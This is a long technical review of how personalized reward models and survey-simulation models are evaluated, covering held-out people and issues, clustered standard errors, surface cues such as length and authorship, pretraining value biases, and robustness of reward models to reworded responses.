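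The result also depends on what information the model has about the new person. A pooled model should score about the same on new people and new issues together as on new issues alone. An adaptive model has to infer what Dora cares about from her views on taxes and immigration, then apply that to an issue on which it has no examples of anyone's judgement.

The test uses up a lot of data. If researchers hold out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the issues, they can train on only 64% of the grid. Another 32% combines a new person with a known issue or a known person with a new issue, and only 4% combines a new person with a new issue. Raj's experiment on PRISM had about 26,900 pairs, so 4% would be fewer than 1,100 pairs, spread over four or five of the dataset's 22 topics. Rotating the held-out fifths would test every cell of the grid, but it would take 25 training runs.

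### The same problem with proteins

Biologists ran into this problem when they tried to predict whether two proteins bind. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, compared seven prediction methods, sorting test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training. The table gives scores for three of these methods on human proteins, taken from *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding one, so guessing gives 0.5.

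| Method | Random split | Both proteins seen | One seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a pairwise kernel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Heuristic method | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| *Support vector machine, shortcut removed* | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Most of the advantage on familiar proteins came from a shortcut. Some proteins appear mainly in interacting pairs, so a method can learn that they usually interact without learning anything about the specific pair. When Park and Marcotte rebuilt the data to suppress this shortcut, the support vector machine's score on familiar proteins fell from 0.85 to 0.60, while its score with neither protein seen hardly changed. The random split also gave a misleading ranking of the methods. The heuristic came last of the three on that split but first when one protein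 was new. In a survey, the counterpart of a protein that appears mainly in interacting pairs is a respondent who agrees with almost everything, or a proposal that almost everybody supports.

In Park and Marcotte's random splits, both proteins had appeared in training for more than 99% of test pairs. Among all possible pairs of human proteins, both had appeared in only 19.2%, one in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%. Preference models face a worse mismatch between testing and use. If training covers 1% of a chatbot's users and 60% of the issues they raise, only 0.6% of the model's predictions concern a known person on a known issue, and about 40% concern a new person on a new issue.

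Park and Marcotte therefore recommend a separate score for each class of pair. Some work on preferences still combines the classes into one score. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a personalized reward model on 1,000 pairs from simulated users in the training data and 1,000 from 20 unseen simulated users. It reports a single accuracy for all 2,000 pairs, which could hide lower accuracy on the unseen users.

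Later methods for predicting protein interactions reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, retested several and found that they did no better than chance when the test proteins were both absent from the training data and dissimilar to the proteins in it. They also scrambled which proteins interacted in the training data, keeping each protein's number of partners the same. Scores on an ordinary random split fell only slightly, so they had hardly depended on the real interactions.

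Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) then got above chance in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction* by giving the methods representations from ESM-2, a large model pretrained on protein sequences. One older method rose from 53% to 63%. No design they tried passed 65%, and the choice of design mattered less than the pretrained representations. Reward models already start from pretrained language models, so they probably won't fall all the way to chance on new people and new issues. But the protein results are a reason not to credit a personalization method with accuracy that comes from pretraining.

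### A guarantee for sampled people and issues

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, applies it to populations too large to survey completely. The data are randomly sampled pairs of an individual and an issue, each with that individual's view on the issue. A procedure uses these data to choose an answer to every issue, including issues not in the sample. Qiu's examples include juries, legislatures and language models trained on preference data.

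For yes-or-no issues, Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[C(i_k)=o_k\big]-\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\big[M_i(C(i))\big]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every set of answers C that the procedure is allowed to choose, provided that

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

- n is the number of sampled judgements, and the kth judgement is the answer oₖ to issue iₖ.
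- C(i) is the collective answer to issue i, and Mᵢ(C(i)) is the share of the population that agrees with it.
- D is the distribution from which the issues come, which gives more important issues a higher probability.
- ε is the largest error allowed, and c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified.
- V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the permitted sets of answers include every possible combination.

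Agreement in a large enough sample is close to agreement in the whole population, averaged over all issues. The sample size needed does not depend on how many people or issues exist. It grows slightly faster than V, and halving the error takes a little over four times as many judgements. If the procedure picks the permitted answers that agree with the most sampled judgements, the result is within 2ε of the best it could have picked.

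This is possible for unseen issues because the permitted answers are restricted. If the procedure may only answer yes to everything or no to everything, V is 1, and a judgement on any issue helps to settle all the others. If it may answer each of 1,000 issues separately, V is 1,000, and judgements about taxes don't help with assisted dying. In a related result that assumes no connection between issues, the required sample grows in proportion to the number of issues. But restricting the answers doesn't make people's opinions more connected. If the best permitted answers agree with 55% of the population's judgements, the theorem guarantees only that the procedure will come close to 55% agreement.

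The bound holds for all permitted answers at once. Unlike the bound by Barreto and colleagues for a finished model, it therefore still applies after training has selected the answers that fit the sample best. However, V is enormous for a modern neural network, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what generalization depends on than for deciding how many annotators to hire.

It also concerns the population's average agreement with a single collective answer per issue, which is what a pooled model gives. It does not guarantee that Dora, or any minority, will agree with that answer.

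The largest gap for our purposes is that training and use must draw issues from the same distribution. Suppose the collective answers agree with 80% of people's judgements on economic issues and 40% on religious ones. If 90% of sampled issues are economic, average agreement is 76%, and a larger sample will only estimate that figure more precisely. If users then raise the two kinds equally often, agreement falls to 60%. A held-out topic is the extreme case, because it has no chance of appearing in the training sample. Qiu names strategic behaviour and the amount of computation required as subjects for further work, but doesn't discuss a change in the distribution of issues.

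### Why test sets are smaller than they look

Qiu's theorem also assumes that every judgement is an independent draw, whereas real test sets return to the same people and topics again and again. Raj's model was right on 64% of 5,402 pairs from 278 new participants. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 points. Now suppose that the pairs had also come from just eight held-out topics, and that the model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 15 between topics. The standard error would be about

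$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{278}+\frac{15^2}{8}}=\sqrt{0.36+28.13}\approx 5.3\ \text{points},$$

nearly all of it from the topics. (Random variation between single pairs adds less than 0.1.) The usual 95% margin would run from about 54% to 74%, and the 5,402 pairs would be worth about as much as 80 independent ones.

| People | Topics | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 278 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2,780 | 8 | 5.3 |
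| 278 | 22 | 3.3 |
| 278 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 28 | 100 | 2.4 |

Using ten times as many people would make no visible difference to the standard error. A test with 28 people judging 100 topics would be more precise than one with 2,780 people judging eight. The 15-point spread between topics is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With a spread of 5 points, the standard error would still be 1.9, almost three times the naive figure.

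Psychologists have argued about this for half a century. Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticized experiments on language that treated the participants as a sample but the words as the only ones of interest. Such an analysis supports conclusions about other people reading the same words, but not about other words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, showed that ignoring variation among either participants or stimuli can cause substantial bias, and proposed statistical models that estimate both.

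Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) report in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that, in many designs with a fixed number of stimuli, recruiting more participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which may be far below 100%. They call this result surprising. Studies tend to have many more participants than stimuli. The paper cites a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or objects for them to judge.

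When two models are compared on the same test, the uncertainty in one model's lead depends on how much that lead varies from topic to topic. If the lead has a standard deviation of 4 points across topics, the average lead over eight topics has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard correction for language-model tests, clustered standard errors, which add up how far the scores within each group of related questions rise and fall together. The formula groups the data in only one way, so a researcher who clusters by person would still miss the variation between topics. *GYROval* (2026) also notes that these estimates tend to be too small when there are few groups, and that a common rule of thumb is to have about 50.

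Published tests of new issues fall well short of that. Bakker and colleagues held out 14 clusters of questions, and Tessler and colleagues held out 12. If the new questions in the study by Cao and colleagues count as two topics, political participation and political systems, the finding that new questions are harder than new countries may apply mainly to political questions.

### Tests with both sides new

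A few experiments change the people and the questions together. Bakker and colleagues tested their model on held-out topics, but the model could read each participant's opinion on the issue. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM using correct answers supplied by language models. *Personalized RewardBench* trained its adaptive models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and tested them on its own users and questions. The small benefit it found from a user's history is therefore more informative than it would be if the users were familiar.

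Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, designed a test specifically for new people in new settings. Their reward model takes a sample of someone's writing, generates reasoning about its style, and scores two other texts by how well they match it. They trained it on about 17,200 pairs based on news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. One test used five new authors. Another used three new authors in genres that were also absent from training (blog posts, interview transcripts and chat logs).

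| Model | New authors, news articles | New authors, mixed-genre collection | New authors, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| PersRM-R1, supervised training only | 86.1% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| PersRM-R1, full training | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |

Full training improved the seven-billion-parameter model by 18.8 points on the mixed-genre collection and by 19.9 points on the new genres, so the whole gain carried over. Supervised training alone improved it by 11.9 and 9.8 points, so most of that gain carried over. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned principles of personal preference and did not just overfit to the training topics.

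A serious weakness of the test in new genres is that it has 439 pairs but only three authors, one of whom also supplied validation data in other genres. If accuracy varied by 5 points between authors and 5 between genres, the standard error with three authors and three genres would be about 4 points. The drop from 94.6% to 92.3% is therefore compatible with no loss or with a considerably larger one. The improvement over the original model is far too big to be explained by this variation, though it might differ for other authors.

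The larger Llama model did slightly better in the new genres without any of this training, so matching a writing sample evidently doesn't require knowledge that a model can get only from preference data. A new genre also isn't necessarily a new issue, since someone can make the same argument about gender discrimination in an essay and in a blog post.

Nobody in the study chose between the texts, either. The researchers labeled a text as preferred if the same author wrote it, or if it was a copy of the author's writing with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text came from another author or a language model. A model could get many pairs right by spotting near-copies or machine-written prose. Even a model that recognized style perfectly would be predicting who wrote a text rather than which text a person prefers, and people who write long, rambling emails may well prefer to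 receive short ones.

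## Surface cues that survive the usual splits

Holding out people, groups, countries or issues usually changes only who judges and what they judge. The held-out participants in a PRISM test rated responses from the same 21 language models as everyone else, on the same scale and in the same study. A cue that comes from any of these shared conditions helps a reward model as much on the test pairs as on the training pairs.

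Suppose people prefer chatbot A's responses to chatbot B's 70% of the time because A makes fewer mistakes. A also opens every response with a one-line summary, and B never does. A reward model that only detects the summary will still be 70% accurate with new judges on pairs that compare A with B. Its accuracy drops to 50% when A wrote both responses, because both have the summary.

### Which judgements a model has to memorize

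Verhoeven and colleagues searched for such cues by comparing how well a reward model predicts a judgement when it has trained on that judgement and when it hasn't. The difference is the judgement's counterfactual memorization:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(a \succ b)\mid \text{pair in training}\big]}_{\text{training memorization}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(a \succ b)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{testing generalization}}$$

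Here a is the response the person chose, b is the one they rejected, and P is the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the difference is 0.05, and the model could have predicted the choice from other people's judgements. If they are 0.95 and 0.35, the difference is 0.60, and the model gets the pair right only by memorizing it.

To estimate the two averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset. They split the data by user, so all of a user's pairs were in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, whose annotators live in India and the United States. The models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. After three passes through the data,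 they were right on 63% of held-out pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Accuracy was higher after one pass, at 65% and 72%, but the researchers trained for longer to study memorization. A model stopped at its best point would probably memorize less.

They then looked for features that separate the pairs a model can predict from those it has to memorize. They compared the chosen and rejected responses on 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and whether the response did what the user asked, and added the datasets' information about users and the models that wrote the responses. They used a small network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair from all this information. It explained between 38% and 63% of the variation in performance, depending on the dataset and on whether the pairs were used in training. Shapley values, from game theory, divide each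 prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of the contribution from each group of features.

| Feature group | PRISM: trained pairs | PRISM: held-out pairs | Community Alignment: trained pairs | Community Alignment: held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | one writer only | one writer only |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
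| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The user's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

In PRISM, models did better on pairs they had trained on when the gap between the participant's two ratings was wider. On held-out pairs, the gap made almost no difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would use general rules for the clear cases and memorize only the close ones. The loss may instead encourage memorizing clear cases, because a model can keep lowering it by widening the gap between its scores on pairs it already gets right. The loss for PRISM also took the size of the rating gap into account, which could have produced some of the pattern, but the pattern was similar for Community Alignment, where the loss didn't.

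This is discouraging if the aim is to learn what people care about, since they presumably feel most strongly about pairs that involve those things. But a strong preference can also be idiosyncratic, and no pooled model could predict such a preference for an unseen person.

### Who wrote the response and who joined when

In PRISM, the most influential feature was which model wrote each response. The reward models did not receive this information, so they must have picked it up from the text. Their average rewards put the 21 response-writing models in much the same order as the participants' ratings did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). When a participant preferred a response from a generally less popular model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not.

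By a rough calculation, a reward model that recognized only which model wrote each response could reach 63% accuracy on PRISM. Opening prompts have responses from different models, but in later turns one model writes both responses. With about 8,000 conversations and 27,200 turns, the later turns supply up to a third of the pairs. The reward model would have to guess on those pairs, so to reach 63% overall it would need to be right on about 70% of the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for opening and later turns would show how closely actual results match this estimate, and would need no new data.

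However, the reward models did better on Community Alignment, where one language model wrote every response, than on PRISM. Reward models can therefore reach this level of accuracy without using cues to who wrote a response.

The user's background had the strongest influence on held-out pairs in Community Alignment, mostly because the models did much worse on unseen annotators with no more than a secondary education. This group differed from the other annotators in how it was recruited, because nearly all of its members joined in a second wave, which made up 13% of annotators and was meant to bring in people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or in the topics they raised.

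Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized a by-product of how the dataset was built, but the result may have a different explanation. Each model trained on most of the second wave, so any useful cue those annotators' judgements shared should have helped with the rest of the wave. The models did poorly on the rest, which looks more like learning the majority's preferences and memorizing the second wave's exceptions one by one. Education and recruitment also coincide too closely in these data to tell which of them matters. Either way, a random split by user hides the problem, because the first wave makes up 87% of the people in an average test set.

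### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

Length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs in PRISM as on trained ones. The reward models generalized well to pairs in which the person chose the longer or more complex response, but had to memorize pairs in which the person chose the simpler one. The models also readily predicted that people would choose a response that did what they asked, but did much worse when people chose a refusal.

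In a second analysis, Verhoeven and colleagues derived the features from the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representation into a small number of separate features, and had another language model describe what each feature responded to. In PRISM, the chosen responses in the easiest pairs were long, neutral and fully compliant, while those in the most memorized pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs whose chosen responses took a side on politically charged subjects fell in between, with middling performance in both training and testing. Pairs on which most people agree therefore raise the held-out average, which hides weaker results on controversial subjects. The analysis found much less of a pattern in Community Alignment.

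All these results are associations. To show that a reward model uses length, researchers would have to change its internal representation or the response. The estimates for single pairs are also noisy. If the probability for a pair varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over five held-out runs has a standard error of about 0.09.

One billion parameters is small for a reward model, so the researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment on PRISM, with a three-billion-parameter model and ten training runs. The same groups of features ranked highest. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The researchers draw no conclusions about models with more than ten billion parameters.

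### What a reward model brings from pretraining

Reward models start from pretrained language models, and no split of the preference data holds out the text those models learned from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretrained model's biases survive preference training.

They compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They used 54 variations of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and ranked words by the reward each model gave them as answers. The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure concern with agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success), and communion, which covers relationships (love, friends).

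The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the "greatest thing" questions, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations and reversed for the "worst thing" questions. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. Before any preference training, the original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

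Published reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped. Further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection suggested that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs. A third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, kept a strong leaning towards communion even with that many. A large gap also remained between two published models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

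When the preference data don't settle a question, a reward model's answer tends to depend on the language model it was trained from, which makes a good held-out score harder to interpret. Two reward models can agree on nearly all the held-out pairs and still rank freedom and love differently, because few of the pairs involve that choice. A developer might then attribute a chatbot's behaviour to the annotators' values when it is partly due to the choice between Llama and Gemma as the starting model.

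Knowledge from pretraining may be as good as knowledge from preference data. People wrote the pretraining text, and a reward model can learn from it to favour honest answers. If it does, the annotators' judgements explain less of its success on unseen people, and collecting more judgements may not extend that success. The starting model's score before preference training would be a useful baseline, as in the survey studies, which compare their models before and after fine-tuning.

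The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, which are very unlike normal chatbot responses, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models themselves. But the leaning also appears in larger models. In the original language models, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters.

### When the best response depends on the prompt

One way to test for a cue is to change which response is best while keeping the responses the same. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark on this principle:

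1. They took a prompt from an existing collection, such as a request to define armed robbery.
2. Language models wrote four responses to it that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. A language model read all four and wrote four new prompts, each of which makes a different response the best one. A request for a precise legal definition suits a terse, formal response, while someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers needs a long, casual one.
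4. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice.

The benchmark has 1,097 of these sets, with 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts. Every pair of responses is scored in both directions, since each response is the right choice for one of the prompts. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher is therefore right once and wrong once on every pair, and it picks the best of the four responses for exactly a quarter of the prompts.

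| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Any fixed ranking that ignores the prompt* | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| *Random ranking* | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked to check each response | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

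Zhou and Li tested 24 models, and none scored above about 70% on pairs or 49% on picking the best of four. These scores are well above what a fixed preference for length or any other style could achieve. But even the most accurate reward model changed its ranking in 42% of cases when only the prompt's wording changed.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the last row, is a general-purpose chat model not trained as a dedicated reward model. It scored 16.8 points above chance, compared with 20.0 for the best reward model, which suggests that a model can recognize a suitable response without much preference training. The difference between the scores doesn't measure what preference training added, because the two were trained from different starting models.

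A consistent ranking alone isn't reassuring. Two models trained with DPO ranked the responses consistently in 56% and 59% of cases but were only 54% to 55% accurate on pairs. We would expect this if the rankings depended mostly on the responses and hardly at all on the prompt.

RMGAP is a limited test of values because its prompts spell out what the user needs. It tests whether a model can apply a stated preference, not whether it has learned an unstated one. The language model that wrote each prompt had read the responses, so the prompt's tone may match the intended response's, and a reward model could do fairly well by pairing formal prompts with formal responses. We also don't know how far 70% is from the highest achievable score, because language models produced and reviewed the intended answers and people inspected only a fifth of the sets.

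### New words for the same answer

RMGAP rewords the prompts. Rewording the responses tests whether a reward depends on what a response means or on the particular words in it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of computing a reward. An explicit reward model turns its internal representation of the whole response into a score. With DPO, in contrast, the reward is implicit in how training changed the probability of a response:

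$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same pairs and loss.

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that express agreement and four that express disagreement, and always marked agreement as preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both then scored 100% on new statements with the same responses. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit models fell to about 2%. A test that held out only the statements would have shown no difference between the two kinds of model.

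The reason is easiest to see with one-word responses. Suppose people choose "Yes" over "No". In the last layer of a language model, each word has its own list of weights. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", so training that layer changes only the weights for those two words. The rewards for "Sure" and "Nope" remain equal however long training continues. An explicit model has a single list of weights, which it applies to the representation of every response. If "Sure" has a similar representation to "Yes", its reward rises too.

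The proof assumes one-word responses and representations that don't change during training. With longer responses, raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place. Paraphrases consist largely of such words, so accuracy can fall below 50%.

Razin and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they used ordinary preference data. The table shows averages over six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

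| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Held-out pairs, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

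After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs. On mathematics from another benchmark, the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. After training on general chat, however, explicit models did ten points worse than implicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Explicit models also depend on wording to some extent, since paraphrasing and translation lowered their accuracy by almost nine points.

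*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the worst case. The researchers started with pairs that an explicit reward model judged correctly and found the words in each response that most affected the rewards. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite the responses at those points without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the reward model changed its choice. The table gives the results for harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The last column, which can be calculated from the other two, is the share of all pairs that a model judged correctly both before and throughout the search.

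| Reward model | Accuracy before rewording | Correct choices that rewording reversed | Correct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 37% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 40% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 25% |

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would change the result, because the search kept going until it found one that did. Rewriting a response without changing how it comes across is also hard. In one published example, the rewrite adds "Wow" to the start of a calm reply to someone who drinks to feel better, and a person might reasonably prefer the original.

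Reversals were more common on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, at 60% to 64%. These rates are hard to interpret because the reward models initially matched the labels on only 14% to 28% of pairs, far below chance. The researchers labelled an answer wrong if it differed too much from a reference answer by an automatic measure, so some "wrong" answers may have been right.

They also added a closing sentence to each response, warning that the better one might be harmful and describing the worse one as safe. On the harmlessness pairs, this reversed about a third of the Skywork models' correct choices and 76% of Beaver's. However, people might also take a warning into account, because it is information.

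A correction trained on the Llama-based model's internal features repaired 81% of the reversals caused by added sentences, but only 21% of those caused by paraphrase. An added sentence produces a distinctive pattern that a developer can remove. Dependence on wording seems to be spread across many features, some of which probably also carry meaning.

### When people want the longer answer

Length, compliance and authorship can be part of what people want. A longer explanation often contains more information, most people who ask a question want an answer rather than a refusal, and a more capable chatbot usually writes better responses. A reward model that ignored all of these would predict people's choices less accurately and would be wrong about what many of them value.

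Length alone can't explain the better scores either. In the helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues studied, always choosing the longer response would be right less than 60% of the time, well below the accuracy of reward models trained on those datasets.

This also weakens one of Verhoeven and colleagues' conclusions. They describe length as overused because it influences predictions more on held-out pairs than on trained ones. But even an ideal predictor would show this pattern, because length isn't needed to predict a choice that was in the training data but may be one of the few clues available for a choice that wasn't.

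Researchers could test whether a reward model overuses a cue such as length by comparing its probabilities with people's choices. Suppose people choose the longer response in 65% of the held-out pairs where one response is at least twice as long as the other. A model that gives the longer response an average probability of 65% in those pairs is using length about as much as it should, whereas an average of 80% would be too high.

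The defence works less well for RMGAP, where the prompt makes clear whether a long or short response is wanted. A reward model that treated length as people do would score well by favouring long responses to some prompts and short responses to others, but the models tested do this only part of the time. The pairs on which a country's participants contradict a general reward model serve a similar purpose, but the researchers selected those disagreements from existing data instead of creating them.

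Comparing average probabilities can also miss the problem. Suppose half of the prompts call for detail, and people choose the longer response 90% of the time, while the other half call for brevity, and people choose the longer response 40% of the time. The average is 65%. A reward model that predicts a 65% chance of people choosing the longer response on every prompt matches that average, but it always favors the longer response, so it disagrees with 60% of people's choices on the prompts that call for brevity.

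## The tests that current practice leaves out

In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani argue that new questions, new groups, new combinations of attributes and later periods test different abilities, so a model that passes one test may fail another. For example, a model that is accurate about young people and about women can still be wrong about young women. They also point out that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model has identified their reasons.

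### What the main studies held out

Four recent studies fill some of the gaps. *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested product recommenders on new shoppers and on later purchases. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a survey model on unfamiliar combinations of attributes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict some of a Taiwanese voter's answers from the rest. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept every country's version of an international survey question on the same side of the data split.

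The table covers a sample of the literature. It has an entry only where a paper states what it held out for testing. If the held-out data is narrower or broader than the column heading, the entry specifies what it was.

| Study | Individuals | Groups | Countries | Issues | People and issues together | Later period | Source of responses | Method of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | yes | | | | | | | |
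| Barreto and colleagues | yes | | | | | | | |
| *LoRe* | yes | | | | | | | |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | yes | | | | | | | |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | yes | | | | | | | |
| Oh and colleagues | yes | | | | | | | |
| Suh and colleagues | | yes | | questions, some topics | | | | |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | | yes | Brazil, Oceania | | | | | |
| Cao, Liu and colleagues | | | yes | topics | yes | | | |
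| Ziaei | | | | questions | | | | |
| Ku and colleagues | | | | questions | | | | |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | | | | questions | | | | |
| Bakker and colleagues | yes | | | topics | yes | | | |
| Tessler and colleagues | yes | | | topics | yes | | | |
| Li and colleagues | yes | | | genres | yes | | | |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | yes | | | questions | yes | | | |
| Cao, Pan and colleagues | yes | combinations | | questions | yes | | | |
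| Le and colleagues | | | | whole datasets | | | whole datasets | |
| Razin and colleagues | | | | subject areas | | | reworded responses | |
| Agarwal and colleagues | | | | | | | | yes |
| Keswani and colleagues | | | | | | yes | | |
| Goel and colleagues | yes | | | | | yes | | |

Twelve of the 22 studies held out individuals, and twelve held out questions, topics or something similar. Two tested on a later period, and one changed the method of asking. None held out the chatbots that wrote some of the responses while keeping the rest of the test the same.

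### Preference pairs with new people and new issues

Six of the studies tested new people and new issues together, but none cleanly tests a reward model on ordinary choices between responses. Some predicted survey answers, some gave the model the person's own opinion on the issue, and the others determined the correct answers from written criteria or authorship. A test with real preference pairs would show how well a reward model predicts an unseen person's choice on an issue for which it has no examples. The data would need a topic label for each prompt and many people per topic. Community Alignment's shared prompts are a good basis for such a dataset.

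Such a test also needs a ceiling, an estimate of the best accuracy a model could achieve. Ku and colleagues estimated one for survey answers by training a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, on about 960 people's answers to both the old and the new questions. It predicted other people's answers correctly 58.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was correct 46.6% of the time, and the best of three language models, with no training on the survey, reached 52.1%. Ku and colleagues describe this as roughly 90% of the ceiling, but the language model closed only 47% of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and the ceiling. It had also been given the overall distribution of answers to each new question, which a model would lack for a truly new issue.

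Researchers should repeat the test with several starting models. Wu, Chen and colleagues applied the fine-tuning method of Cao, Liu and colleagues to 730 questions and tested it on 1,191 others. The average Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from people's answers was 0.217 with one starting model and 0.539 with another. Naming the country in the prompt, without fine-tuning, gave a distance of 0.394 for the second model, so fine-tuning on the 730 questions had made its predictions for the new ones worse.

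### Familiar attributes in unfamiliar combinations

Cao, Pan and colleagues trained a small add-on to a language model for each of 106 attribute values, such as "widowed" or "Kenya". To imitate a person, their system, PARADE, adds together the add-ons for that person's eight attributes. The reasoning behind it is that each attribute shifts the model's score for an answer by a fixed amount:

$$s_g(a) - s_0(a) \approx \sum_{v \in g}\big[s_v(a) - s_0(a)\big]$$

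Here s₀(a) is the score of answer a with no description of the person, s_v(a) is its score given attribute v alone, and s_g(a) is its score given the whole profile g. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, and the model converts them into probabilities.

An additive model leaves out interactions, where two attributes together have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose 50% of older men, 50% of older women, 40% of young men and 70% of young women support a proposal. An additive model fitted to the first three groups would estimate that being young lowers support by 10 points and that gender has no effect. It would then predict 40% support among young women, which is 30 points too low. A test on women in general might barely show the error.

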